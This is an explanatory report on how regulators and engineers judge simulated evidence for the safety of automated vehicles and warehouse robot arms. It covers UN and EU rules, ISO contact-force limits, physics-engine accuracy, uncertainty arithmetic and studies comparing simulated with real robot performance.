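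- **UN Regulation No. 185:** This one is for countries that use type-approval. The United Nations (2026) notified them of the draft on 30 July 2026, with the number still in square brackets. The regulation counts as adopted, and enters into force, unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. In December 2026 it is therefore not in force, and it can't be before the end of January 2027.

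The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 that both texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and later monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests (session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). This gives simulation a larger role than a fixed list of track tests would. In June, negotiators proposed an amendment to the global regulation that would require manufacturers to document each simulator's scope and identify its limitations (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

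The authority can also run confirmatory tests to check the manufacturer's claims. In April 2026 the European Commission proposed guidance under which these tests could be virtual, as long as they stay within the simulator's scope (summarized by GlobalAutoRegs). A virtual repeat can reveal that a manufacturer left out bad results or chose easy scenarios, but a repeat on the manufacturer's own simulator will also reproduce that simulator's errors.

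### Who should check the simulator

In the US, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers, told NHTSA that the draft's section on simulation was "extremely prescriptive", down to the qualifications of individual staff, but gave no clear benchmark for "sufficient" validation. Consumer Reports (2026) instead worried about too little oversight, because US manufacturers certify their own vehicles and a safety case could become an "unreviewed self-attestation" without independent assessment.

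The industry is right that an open-ended duty to validate is hard to plan for. Agreeing on the threshold before the tests begin would address this better than a universal benchmark, which would be wrong for many tests, as the braking example shows. Consumer Reports has the stronger point about review, because a manufacturer that chooses the scenarios, the measure and the threshold can pass its own test too easily.

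Euro NCAP awards safety ratings to new cars. Under its *Safe Driving Crash Avoidance Virtual Testing* (2025), a manufacturer first compares its simulator with its own physical tests, then uses the simulator to predict the car's results across a grid of test conditions. Euro NCAP picks cells of the grid at random and tests a real car under those conditions. The protocol is used to rate cars, not to approve them for sale, but the method would suit a safety case.

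For instance, the warehouse company could submit predictions for its 60 combinations of box weight, handover height and light level, and an outside assessor could repeat ten of them, chosen at random, on the real robot with a dummy. If the simulator is badly wrong in 12 of the 60, the assessor will find at least one of those about 91% of the time. If it is wrong in only three, the assessor will miss all three about 57% of the time. Random checks can therefore miss a few dangerous combinations even though they usually expose a generally poor simulator.

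### Robots that work near people

The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, from the International Organization for Standardization. The new edition came out in February 2025. Part 1 covers the robot, and part 2 covers the complete installation, including the gripper, the load and the workplace. The standard is voluntary, but manufacturers commonly use it to show that they comply with the law.

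The 2025 edition incorporates an earlier specification, ISO/TS 15066 (2016), which limits how hard a robot may press on each part of the body. For a person trapped against something, the limit is 140 newtons at the chest and hands, the figure the warehouse company chose, and 65 newtons at the face. The specification also limits pressure. A box corner that presses on the breastbone with 140 newtons over one square centimetre meets the force limit but exceeds the pressure limit of 120 newtons per square centimetre. The company's single quantity of interest is therefore too simple, and its simulator would also have to predict where the box touches the worker and over what area.

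To prove that contact with a robot is safe, engineers usually measure force and pressure with a sensor, fitted with springs and padding that imitate the body part, at the places where the finished robot could hit someone. Simulation can help them choose those places, but ISO 10218 has no procedure like the one in the EU's handbook for showing that a simulator is good enough to replace the measurement.

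The standard also requires any function that protects people to be highly reliable, which is hard to demonstrate for a neural network. Installers therefore tend to add a separate, conventionally programmed safety controller that monitors speed and force and can stop the arm whatever the policy commands. The proof of safety then depends mostly on that controller.

This design is sensible, but the policy still matters because it determines how fast the arm is moving when it touches someone. Suppose the box compresses by 1 millimetre for every 20 newtons and the arm arrives at 0.3 metres per second. The force then rises by 6 newtons every millisecond. A safety controller that needs 10 milliseconds to act must trip at 80 newtons or less to keep the peak from exceeding 140 newtons, even if the arm then stops instantly. At 0.6 metres per second, it would have to trip at 20 newtons, and ordinary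 handovers would set it off.

Legged and humanoid robots need different safety evidence from robot arms. Cutting the power is the usual way to make an arm safe, but it makes a robot that has to balance fall over, possibly onto someone, so tests of its emergency stop will have to include the fall. ISO has been drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that need active control to stay upright.

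### The Machinery Regulation and the AI Act

In the EU, robots also fall under machinery law. The Machinery Regulation (EU 2023/1230) replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Both require the manufacturer to assess the risks and keep a technical file with the results of its calculations and tests. For autonomous machines whose safety depends on sensor data, the new regulation also requires the file to describe, where appropriate, the system's limitations and the data, development, testing and validation behind it. Simulated results can go into the file, but the regulation has no criteria for judging them.

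It does require an outside body to assess systems with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform a safety function. Lawyers could argue about whether a frozen policy is self-evolving. If a conventional safety controller performs all the safety functions, the requirement probably doesn't apply, which gives companies another reason to add such a controller.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, originally classed AI as high-risk if it was a safety component of a machine that needed such an outside assessment. Developers of high-risk systems must test them against metrics and probability thresholds set in advance, and keep signed test reports. The warehouse's target violation rate could serve as one of these thresholds, but the Act's testing duties include no criteria for a simulator's credibility.

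The AI Act's high-risk rules for AI in products were due to apply on 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them to as late as August 2028 through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. A headline listed with ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that this law has entered into force. The company should check the amended Act for the new date and for how requirements are now divided between it and the Machinery Regulation, since many guides still describe the original version.

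| Rule | Position in December 2026 | Treatment of simulated tests |
|---|---|---|
| EU 2022/1426 | In force since September 2022 | Accepted with a credibility assessment, but not in place of the listed physical tests |
| UN Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Adopted; binding only through national law | Accepted alongside track and road tests, with documented scope and limitations |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Not yet in force | Part of the manufacturer's evidence; the authority can run confirmatory tests |
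| ISO 10218:2025 | Published; voluntary | Useful for planning; contact limits usually need measurement |
| Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Not excluded; no credibility criteria |
| AI Act, high-risk rules for products | Not yet applicable | Not excluded; no credibility criteria |

### What a robot company can borrow

The EU's requirements for the handbook would suit robot arms almost unchanged. They include stored versions, repeatable runs, stated limitations, trained staff and a comparison with real tests. Vehicle manufacturers must also show in a yearly report that performance in service is consistent with the assessment before sale. A similar report would be just as useful for robot arms, because it can reveal simulator errors that earlier tests missed.

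The scenarios carry over less well to a warehouse. Vehicle tests include roundabouts, toll stations and motorway exits, and manufacturers can share a catalogue of them because roads and traffic rules are broadly alike. The EU also lets a manufacturer argue that its vehicle adds no risk compared with a human driver in each safety-relevant scenario. The warehouse company has no human baseline for that comparison unless someone has recorded how often workers injure each other while passing boxes.

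The outputs differ too. Vehicle tests commonly measure time to collision, the time left before two objects meet if neither changes speed. This suits a machine that should never touch anyone. In a successful handover, time to collision always falls to zero, so the relevant measure is force.

The robot's mobile base is much closer to a car, and the best model for it is probably automated valet parking, in which a driverless car moves slowly around a confined site. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added physical tests for this use but did not change the criteria for simulators. Testers place an object the size of the smallest person the system can detect around the parked car, behind a bend, and at the top and bottom of a ramp. The 2022 regulation already had a car-park test in which a pedestrian dummy steps out from behind an obstruction at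 5 km/h. In a warehouse, the obstruction would be a shelf, and a person walking at that speed would move 0.7 metres if the base took half a second to react.

For the arm, the company has to write its own scenario catalogue. It could usefully copy a rule from the French transport ministry's guide, DGITM's *Use of scenarios for safety demonstration* (2023), that a catalogue should include other people's unsafe behaviour if it is reasonably foreseeable, such as driving the wrong way or crossing a road suddenly. For a handover, the catalogue would then include a worker who grabs the box early, lets go halfway, or reaches around it with their face close to the gripper. The force limit for contact with the face is 65 newtons.

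## Checking the simulator's numerics and physics

When the arm pushes a box into someone, the force peaks within a few hundredths of a second, and the company's safety claim depends on that peak. Before testing any policy against its catalogue of scenarios, the company should find out how accurately its simulator computes a single contact. It should start with verification, which measures numerical error, because engineers can't judge the physics until they know how much of the result comes from that error.

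### Time steps

A simulator computes the state of the scene at separate moments, usually a few thousandths of a second apart, and approximates what happens in between. Engineers estimate the resulting error by repeating a run with smaller and smaller time steps. Suppose a simulated arm pushes a box into a dummy's chest, and the peak force is 83 newtons with a step of 4 milliseconds, 89 with 2 and 92 with 1. The change halves from 6 newtons to 3, as it should when the error is proportional to the step. Further halvings would add 1.5 newtons, then 0.75 and so on, about 3 in total. The peak force would therefore approach 95 newtons, so the error at 1 millisecond is about 3 newtons.

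If the changes don't shrink in the expected pattern, the steps are still too large or the program has a bug. *Model Validation and Uncertainty Quantification, Volume 3* points out that extremely small steps don't help, because rounding errors eventually outweigh the gain.

Contact makes such studies much harder. In *CENIC*, Kurtz and Castro (2025) used time steps of 1 and 5 milliseconds to simulate a ball falling onto a table. The ball's position was similar in both runs, but its velocity differed sharply at the moment of impact. Force depends on how quickly velocity changes, so peak force is one of the hardest outputs to compute accurately.

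The CENIC simulator chooses its own time step. It compares one full step with two half steps and shortens the step if the results differ too much. To save time, it compares only positions, which is reasonable for a robot that handles dishes but not enough for a safety claim about force. For example, in one of the developers' own tests, a simulated gripper held a peg, and an older integration method produced noisy contact forces even though the positions looked right. Later in the run, the gripper wrongly dropped the peg.

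More forceful contacts can also require smaller time steps. *Physically Accurate Rigid-Body Dynamics in Particle-Based Simulation* (2026) reports that MuJoCo, a widely used physics engine (the part of a simulator that computes forces and motion), became noticeably less accurate as the force on a pushed object increased.

After an impact, tiny differences can grow quickly. If a box's corner catches a shelf a fraction of a millimetre further left, the box may spin the other way. Kurtz and Castro recorded a real robot dropping utensils into a bin and tipping them onto a wire rack, then replayed the robot's movements in simulation. The simulated utensils behaved similarly to the real ones but didn't follow the same paths, as expected in a chaotic system where nothing corrects the differences.

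For the same reason, two simulations with different time steps soon disagree about where a dropped box ends up, even if both are accurate. The company can instead study only the first impact, or compare the distribution of peak forces over 100,000 handovers at each step size. Chance could easily explain a change from 20 violations to 25, but not one from 20 to 60.

### Approximate laws of contact

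Smaller steps reduce the error in solving the simulator's equations, but the equations themselves usually misrepresent contact on purpose. Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues (2023), in *Contact Models in Robotics*, start from three laws for rigid objects:

1. Objects can't overlap, and they push on each other only while they touch.
2. Friction can't exceed a fixed fraction of the force pressing the surfaces together.
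3. Friction on a sliding object acts directly against the sliding.

Satisfying all three at once is hard because whether each contact will stick, slide or separate isn't known in advance. Most engines therefore relax at least one.

| Approach | Engines | What it relaxes | Effect on a sliding box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified friction directions | Bullet, ODE, PhysX | Friction has the same limit in every direction | The box can drift sideways |
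| Convex approximation | MuJoCo, Drake | Objects push only while they touch | The box hovers slightly above the floor |
| RaiSim's method | RaiSim | Friction acts directly against the sliding | The box loses too little energy |

The hovering is often tiny. Its height is the time step times the friction coefficient times the sliding speed, or 0.2 millimetres for a step of 1 millisecond, a coefficient of 0.4 and a speed of half a metre per second. Smaller steps reduce it, but Kurtz and Castro note that in engines with soft contacts, such as MuJoCo, it also depends on a damping setting and doesn't vanish as the step shrinks. A time-step study in such an engine can therefore converge on a wrong answer.

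Soft contacts are a more serious problem for the warehouse. Le Lidec and colleagues describe the softness MuJoCo adds to contacts as a numerical trick with no physical purpose. In a speed test with default settings and a step of 1 millisecond, Kurtz and Castro dropped a model of Spot, a four-legged robot, onto the ground. It sank up to 31 millimetres into the floor in MuJoCo, compared with 6.4 millimetres in CENIC. The two simulators use different contact settings, so the test isn't a fair comparison of their realism. But a contact that is too soft spreads a blow over a longer time and lowers its peak, so it could hide violations.

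The forces may also be ambiguous, because when a gripper holds a box at several points, many combinations of forces would keep it still. Le Lidec and colleagues found that solvers which treat one contact at a time can produce combinations in which the contacts strain against each other, and warn that these may not match a force sensor's readings. The box still moves correctly, so engineers who compare only its motion won't notice any mismatch in the forces.

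Robot simulators offer little help with these checks. According to the review *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), only two engines report how far objects overlap, and the contact sensor in NVIDIA's Isaac Lab has no measure of contact quality. Switching engines isn't a general solution either. *Quantifying the Reality Gap in Robotic Manipulation Tasks* (2018) summarizes earlier comparisons, which found that no engine was best at every task.

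### When the solver decides the outcome

In one simulated task, a learned policy put a can into a basket and let go. Within a single 4-millisecond step, the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second although the robot wasn't touching it. The can flew out, and the benchmark recorded a failure by the policy. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, traced such events to a fixed threshold in the PhysX engine. The threshold made the engine calculate a false overlap of about 2 centimetres between the can and the basket's thin wall, which the engine then removed in one step by throwing the can out.

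They found the error with SimuGuard, a tool that records every physics step and flags objects that start moving faster than the robot or gravity could move them. It can then replay a run exactly, or with one setting changed. On five tasks with thin-walled containers, 40 of the policy's 44 failures included such an event. After the team corrected the threshold, the policy succeeded in 98 of 100 new runs, compared with 89 before.

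An ordinary study of solver settings could have been misleading here. Zhou and colleagues placed the can at 300 positions in the basket without a robot, and in PhysX it flew out from 91% of them. More solver iterations, which should make the result more accurate, barely changed that figure and nearly doubled the can's typical exit speed. In MuJoCo, the can flew out from only 5% of the positions by default, but from 42% with a stiffer contact setting.

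Not all the errors counted against the policy. Another 19 runs on the five tasks succeeded despite a false ejection, and 10 of those failed when the team replayed them with the ejection slowed down. On a different benchmark, some objects stuck to an open gripper. In a handover simulation, a false ejection could be mistaken for a violation, and sticking could hide a failure by holding up a box that should have fallen. SimuGuard's flags also need human review, since fewer than a third were correct on two of the benchmarks.

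For training, *Physical AI* recommends replaying a sample of successful runs with smaller steps, tighter solver tolerances or altered contact settings, and discarding any behaviour that no longer succeeds. This check takes little compute. For a safety test, the company should replay failures and near misses as well. If 6 of its 20 simulated violations disappear under every variation, those 6 are probably artifacts. But deleting them would bias the count downwards unless the engineers searched just as hard for handovers that become violations under the same variations.

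### System identification

Even with accurate numerics, the simulator needs the right values for friction, stiffness and damping. Roboticists fit these values to recordings of the real system, a process called system identification. For parts that are hard to describe with equations, they may train a neural network instead, as the KlaskTron team did for its motors.

In *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, Acosta, Yang and Posa (2021) compared three physics engines with 550 recorded tosses of a 10-centimetre-wide acrylic cube onto a wooden table. For each engine, an optimization program searched for the friction, stiffness and damping that best reproduced the cube's path and rotation.

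| Engine | Average position error (share of cube's width) | Average rotation error | Fitted friction (measured: 0.18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drake | 13.5% | 16.5° | 0.10 |
| Bullet | 14.9% | 16.5° | 0.36 |
| MuJoCo | 25.1% | 21.7° | 0.22 |

All three engines reproduced the overall motion fairly well. Smaller time steps didn't improve the predictions, so much of the remaining error probably came from the contact models. The friction values are more worrying. The researchers had measured friction by tilting the surface, but the best fit for Bullet was twice the measured value and the best fit for Drake was little more than half of it. The fitted value partly compensates for other errors in the engine, so it may stop working when the conditions change, and engineers shouldn't copy it into a different engine.

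MuJoCo also produced longer contacts with lower peak forces, and no single choice of settings fixed its errors across all the tosses. The company would have to check for this first if it used MuJoCo, because the error would make its robot look safer. (The ranking itself may be out of date. Drake, for one, has since changed its contact solver.)

Acosta and colleagues also fitted Drake and MuJoCo to 22 jumps by Cassie, a two-legged robot, using the 50 milliseconds around each landing. A wide range of settings worked about equally well, and they conclude that extensive identification isn't necessary. That is reasonable for predicting motion but not force. In the earlier spring formula, peak force grows with the square root of the stiffness, so if two stiffnesses that differ by a factor of four fit the recorded motion equally well, the peak forces they predict still differ by a factor of two.

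The warehouse company should therefore fit its contact settings to both motion and force-plate recordings. It should also measure friction separately and investigate any large difference between the measured and fitted values. If several combinations of settings fit the recordings equally well, it should keep them all and treat the spread in their predicted forces as part of the uncertainty.

### From a comparison to a force limit

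The company now needs measurements that it didn't use for fitting, and a way to separate the model's error from other sources of error. ASME's V&V 20 standard provides a method for separating them. It was written for fluid flow and heat transfer, but the arithmetic works for force too. Hills explains in *Overview of ASME V&V 20-2009 standard for verification and validation* (2010) that the standard addresses the accuracy of a specified variable at a specified validation point, which is one set of experimental conditions. Suppose that at the company's first validation point, a dry box hits the dummy's chest at 0.3 metres per second. The simulated peak force is 92 newtons and the measured peak is 104.

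The comparison error E is the simulated value minus the measured one:

E = 92 − 104 = −12 newtons

This isn't yet the model's error, because the numerics, the uncertain inputs and the measurement all contribute to it. *Verification and Validation* (2021), a study of turbulence simulations, explains the standard's solution, which is to centre a range for the model error on E and set its width by the validation uncertainty. If the three sources are independent, the validation uncertainty is

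u_val = √(u_num² + u_input² + u_D²)

The numerical uncertainty, u_num, is 3 newtons, from the time-step study. The input uncertainty, u_input, is 8 newtons, which the engineers found by varying the box's stiffness, its mass and the arm's speed within their plausible ranges. The measurement uncertainty, u_D, is 5 newtons, from the sensor's calibration and the scatter between repeated hits. Together they give

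u_val = √(9 + 64 + 25) ≈ 9.9 newtons

Going twice this amount above and below E gives a range of about −32 to +8 newtons for the model error. If the errors follow a bell curve, this range has about a 95% chance of containing the true model error.

The range includes zero, so the company can't show that its model is wrong, but the simulator may understate the force by as much as 32 newtons. A simulated force therefore has to stay below about 108 newtons to support a limit of 140 newtons at this validation point. A simulated peak of 118 newtons passed the earlier margin test, which assumed no bias, but fails this one.

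Even a threshold of 108 newtons is slightly too high for a new handover under similar conditions, because it accounts only for the model error. The new box's stiffness and mass are also uncertain, and the time step still causes some error. If those errors are independent of the ones in the validation test, the threshold falls to about 102 newtons.

The calculation also helps the company decide what to improve. Eliminating the numerical error would raise the 108-newton threshold by only about 1 newton, while halving the input uncertainty by measuring its boxes better would raise it by about 6. A month of work would therefore be better spent on measuring boxes than on using a finer time step.

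Eça, Dowding and Roache (2022) stress in *On the Interpretation and Scope of the V&V 20 Standard* that V&V 20 assesses the model error without regard to whether the result meets any requirement. The company itself added the comparison with 140 newtons, which could invalidate its safety claim. Counting the 20 simulated violations and the 90 near misses from the earlier example, at least 110 of the 100,000 handovers exceed 108 newtons, already more than the target allows. This pessimistic reading assumes that the simulator understates every force by nearly the largest plausible amount. The company can rule that out only with more measurements.

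The simulator needs several validation points, because one point gives little evidence of how it handles damp boxes, faster arms or contact with a hand. ASME's *Verification, Validation and Uncertainty Quantification (VVUQ)* includes a 2024 supplement with a metric for judging several comparisons together. Engineers still have to decide how far they can trust the simulator between those points.

### Simulation-gap functions

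Some control researchers have tried to bound a model's error over a range of states. In the basic experiment, they start the model and a more realistic system in the same state, give both the same command, and measure how much their states differ a moment later.

*Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) reduces the gap to a single number, the largest difference in a set of random samples. The guarantee is again Wilks', applied to states and commands instead of whole runs. Because one number is used for all states, a large error during contact would make the bound just as large for an arm moving through empty air.

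A simulation-gap function, which Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2024), in *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps*, introduced, avoids this by varying with the state x and the command u:

| f̂(x, u) − f(x, u) | ≤ γ(x, u)

Here f is the next state according to the simple model, f̂ is the next state of the more realistic system, and γ is the bound. Engineers can then design a controller for the simple model that tolerates any disturbance up to γ.

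The bound must also hold between the sampled states, so the method assumes that the gap is Lipschitz continuous, meaning it can't change faster than a certain rate as the state changes. If every state is within ε of a sample, the gap can grow by at most that rate times ε, and the researchers add an allowance for this growth.

The allowance can be large. Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, used a neural network for γ and tested it on a small wheeled robot with two position coordinates and two speed commands. Collecting the data and solving the problem took about a day and a half. For one coordinate, the bound at the sampled points was at most 0.11 metres. With the constants they list, their formula adds about 0.2 metres for the points in between, giving a total of up to about 0.3 metres. The robot can move only 0.3 metres along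 that axis in one time step, so the guarantee is valid but too loose to be much use.

Contact is worse, because it either breaks the assumption or makes it useless. If two arms are in nearly the same position, but one just touches a box and the other just misses it, their speeds can be very different a moment later. If the contact is perfectly rigid, no finite rate covers this jump. Stiff contact has a finite rate, but it is so high that the allowance dominates the bound unless the samples are extremely close together.

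The original method assumed a simulator without randomness, and a controller based on it collided with obstacles in 44 of 1,000 runs in a simulator with noise. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) addresses this with a version that repeats each sample many times. This version bounds only the gap in the average next state, so it can't support a claim about rare events. It needs a limit on the variance as well as Lipschitz continuity, and halving the allowance for sampling error takes four times as many repeats. The proof also seems to establish its confidence level for each state and command separately, not for all of them at once.

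Despite their titles, these papers use gap functions to measure the difference between a simple mathematical model and a simulator. The researchers assume that the simulator is close to reality, and they demonstrate the method only on simulated wheeled robots and pendulums. A safety case would need to measure the difference between the company's simulator and the real robot.

A grid of trials might be practical for the warehouse robot's mobile base. Testing ten values for each of two position coordinates and two speed commands would take 10,000 trials, or about 28 hours at ten seconds per trial. An arm with seven joints has seven positions, seven speeds and seven commands, so the same grid would take 10²¹ trials. The company would have to bound something simpler instead, such as the error in the gripper's speed just before contact. That bound would still be useful because the peak force depends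 directly on that speed.

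## Testing whether simulation predicts what the real robot does

In the checks so far, engineers chose the motions, such as pushing a box into a dummy at 0.3 metres per second. But training a policy can favour motions that exploit the simulator's errors, so a simulator that is accurate on the engineers' test motions can still make the policy look safer than it is.

Suppose there are ten ways to hand over a box, each with a real peak force of 125 newtons. The simulator's errors are independent and follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 8 newtons. If an engineer picks one way at random, the simulated force will be right on average. But if a training algorithm picks the way with the lowest simulated force, the simulator will understate the real force by about 12 newtons on average. With 1,000 ways to choose from, the average understatement is about 26 newtons,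 so the chosen handover seems to peak at about 99 newtons.

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this the simulation optimization bias:

bias = E[ max Ĵ(π) ] − max J(π) ≥ 0

Here Ĵ(π) is the average score of policy π over a random sample of simulator settings, J(π) is its average over all possible settings, and each maximum is taken over all policies. E is the average over repeated samples. They show that the bias is never negative, even when the errors in the settings average out to zero, and that it shrinks as the sample grows. This is an argument for domain randomization, but the proof assumes that the real robot's settings come from the same distribution as the simulated ones, so it doesn't cover effects that the simulator leaves out.

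*Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) compared how nine navigation models performed in a real laboratory and in a virtual copy built from a scan of it. Some models had learned to take shortcuts by sliding along walls after a collision, which the simulator allowed, but the real robot stopped when it hit a wall. The correlation between simulated and real success was only 0.18. The team raised it to 0.844 by tuning a few simulator settings for that purpose. The higher figure is therefore closer to calibration than to validation, and would need to be confirmed with new models.

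Engineers can cause the same bias by hand if they keep whichever version scores best in simulation. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) warns that even minor differences between simulation and reality can make it hard to improve a real robot this way.

### Measures of agreement

Most studies score several policies both in simulation and on the real robot, for example by success rate, and calculate the Pearson correlation, r, between the two sets of scores. r is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line and 0 if there is no linear relationship. It doesn't measure how close the simulated scores are to the real ones, so a simulator that reports exactly a tenth of every real violation rate still has an r of 1.

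Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, point out two other weaknesses of r. A simulator can rank every policy correctly and still get a lower r if the points lie on a curve rather than a straight line. When the policies perform about equally well, small random differences can change r drastically.

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, uses only the order of the policies, so it treats a mix-up between two nearly equal policies like one between a good policy and a bad one. Li and colleagues therefore proposed the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV):

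MMRV = average over policies i of the largest | Rᵢ − Rⱼ | among the policies j that the simulator ranks wrongly against i

R is the real score. A policy that the simulator ranks correctly against all others contributes zero to the MMRV. Suppose three policies succeed in 90%, 88% and 40% of real trials. If the simulator swaps the ranks of the first two, the MMRV is 0.013. If it swaps the last two, the MMRV is 0.32. Spearman's ρ is 0.5 in both cases.

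MMRV can be badly misleading when violations are rare. If three policies cause violations in 0.5, 1 and 2 of every 1,000 handovers and the simulator ranks them in reverse order, the MMRV is 0.0013, which looks nearly perfect only because all the rates are tiny.

Researchers can also run paired trials, testing the same policy once on the real robot and once in simulation from matched starting conditions. The share of pairs that agree is a poor measure here too. Suppose 10 of 100 real handovers and 10 of the 100 matching simulated ones are violations, but never in the same pair. The violation rates are identical and 80% of the pairs agree, but the simulator predicted none of the real violations. The company should report what share of the real violations also occurred in simulation, and what share of the simulated violations also occurred on the real robot.

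Even a good simulator will mispredict some individual trials, because moving a box's starting position by a few millimetres can make it slip. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) uses paired trials to estimate real performance. It reduces this problem by averaging 20 simulated runs for each real starting point, all starting within a 2-centimetre square around that point.

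Two trials can also have the same outcome for different reasons. *X2Real* (2026) describes a task on which a policy succeeded in 100% of real trials and 80% of simulated ones, but in different ways in simulation and reality. *Measuring Asset and Scene Reconstruction Effects in Real-to-Sim Robot Evaluation* (2026) therefore compares the stages at which simulated and real trials stop. For a handover, the stages might be grasping, approaching and letting go.

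### SIMPLER, and a policy it misjudged

Li and colleagues developed MMRV to assess SIMPLER, their set of simulated copies of two common robot test set-ups. They tested policies that had learned from demonstrations on real robots to turn camera images and a written instruction into actions. The team aimed only to approximate the real set-ups. They fitted the simulated arm's stiffness and damping to recorded motions, gave the simulated robot and objects colours and textures copied from the real ones, and placed them in front of a photograph of the real background.

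On three tasks with six policies, r averaged 0.924 and MMRV 0.056. Choosing the policy that best reproduces recorded demonstrations, the usual shortcut in machine learning, did much worse, with an r of 0.308. However, three of the six policies were snapshots of one network at different stages of training, including the very beginning. A nearly untrained policy fails everywhere, which widens the range of scores and makes a high correlation easier to get.

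A separate experiment is more convincing because the simulated result came before the real measurement. In simulation, the policy Octo-Base was very sensitive to the colours and texture of the robot's own arm, and RT-1-X was less so. The team then wrapped the real arm in gift paper and found the same difference.

SIMPLER did less well with newer policies. *AutoEval* (2025) compares it with 50 real trials per policy and task.

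| Policy | Task | Successes in SIMPLER | Successes on the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open π0 | Eggplant to basket | 45 of 50 | 7 of 50 |
| Open π0 | Eggplant to sink | 6 of 50 | 47 of 50 |
| MiniVLA | Eggplant to basket | 10 of 50 | 38 of 50 |
| OpenVLA | Close drawer | 2 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Octo | Eggplant to basket | 6 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

A buyer who trusted the simulator would have chosen Open π0 over MiniVLA for the basket task and ended up with a robot that succeeded 14% of the time instead of 76%. Averaging the results of the two eggplant tasks would have hidden this problem, because Open π0 succeeded in 51% of simulated trials and 54% of real ones across both.

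SIMPLER's figures for Octo, a policy from the original study, were within 12 percentage points of its real success rates on all four tasks that both tests included. But Octo failed all 200 real trials, so its results were easy to predict. The experimenters had to build the drawer scene and the sink task, which may explain some of the errors, but not those on the basket task, which came with SIMPLER. *AutoEval* suggests that the remaining differences between simulation and reality affect each policy differently. If so, nobody can validate a simulator once for every policy that might run in it.

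The warehouse company has a further problem because it trained its policy in the simulator it now wants to use as evidence, so the policy could have learned to exploit the simulator's errors. The policies in these tests had no opportunity to exploit SIMPLER's errors because they had learned from real demonstrations. The models that slid along walls are probably a closer precedent for the company's case.

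### Larger studies, and smaller ones

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three simulators using the same five policies and nine tabletop tasks. The experimenters ran 11,800 simulated trials and 1,115 real ones, changing one aspect of the tasks at a time. The table gives Spearman's ρ between the simulated and real rankings.

| Simulator | Changed appearance | Changed layout | Reworded instruction | Unfamiliar objects |
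|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Arena | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| SIMPLER | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | not tested |
| REALM | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

VLA-Arena ranked the policies in the same order as the real robot tests when the wording changed, but its ranking was unrelated to the real one when the blur, contrast or lighting changed. A company that validated it with one kind of change would have learned little about how well it predicts the effects of the others. The figures are also noisy, because five policies in random order would reach a rank correlation (ρ) of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time, and the real ranking is based on only five trials per policy, task and type of change.

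*PolaRiS* (2025) describes a way to turn a short video of a real room into a simulated scene. The experimenters ran 20 real trials per policy in each of six scenes, and the correlation (r) between simulated and real results was at least 0.81 in every scene. In Libero, a popular simulated benchmark, nearly all of the same policies scored between 90 and 95%, although their performance on the real robot ranged from poor to good.

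The team got this agreement only after training the policies further on about 350 simulated demonstrations from other scenes, because small visual differences such as missing shadows had disrupted them. Extra training also helped in REALM, where ten demonstrations per task worked best. With 20, the simulator became worse at showing which changes hurt a policy most. In a safety case, the network tested in simulation may therefore differ slightly from the one on the robot. To avoid this, the company would have to deploy the adjusted policy and use it in the real trials too.

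Many published validations are much smaller. *DREAM* (2026) reports a perfect ranking and an r of at least 0.98 on two tasks, but with only three policies, and a random ranking of three policies will be correct one time in six. Its simulated success rates were also mostly 7 to 14 points too low. The check in *RobotArena ∞* (2025) covers one task and three policies.

*Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) follows policies through training. In one case, simulated and real success both peaked after 5,000 training steps and had fallen sharply by 7,000. Such agreement could help a company choose which version to try on the robot. But again the versions ranged from poor to good, and each had only 16 to 27 trials.

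Delicate tasks seem to be harder to predict. In *X2Real*, the correlation between simulated and real performance was 0.96 for general tasks but 0.74 when three precision tasks were included. The policy put a pair of glasses on a shelf in 70% of real trials but never in simulation. *X2Real* still concludes that the simulator is adequate for evaluating real performance. That may be reasonable for research, but not for a safety case that depends on the glasses task.

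### ManiGuard: success transfers, violations don't

These studies measured only how well robots do their tasks. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also measured how safely they do them. It introduced 200 simulated household tasks, each with an explicit safety rule, such as closing a jar before lifting it or not toppling anything. A program checks the rule at every time step and lets the run continue after a violation, so a run can complete its task despite breaking the rule, or fail without breaking it.

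In simulation, each trained policy broke a rule in 6 to 21% of its successful runs. Policies not trained on these tasks looked 78 to 83% safe, but at least half of that apparent safety came from runs in which the robot never touched a relevant object. The warehouse company should likewise count violations per attempted handover, so that a robot doesn't look safe just because it stands still.

The team then tested the three strongest policies, π0.5, π0 and GR00T N1.6, on a real robot arm. One task was to fetch an object from among crowded tableware, and the other was to open a cabinet drawer without knocking anything over. They ran each task in the original scene and in a changed version, where half the runs had a recoloured target and half had relocated objects. The three policies, two tasks and two scene versions gave twelve settings, each with 30 simulated and 30 real runs.

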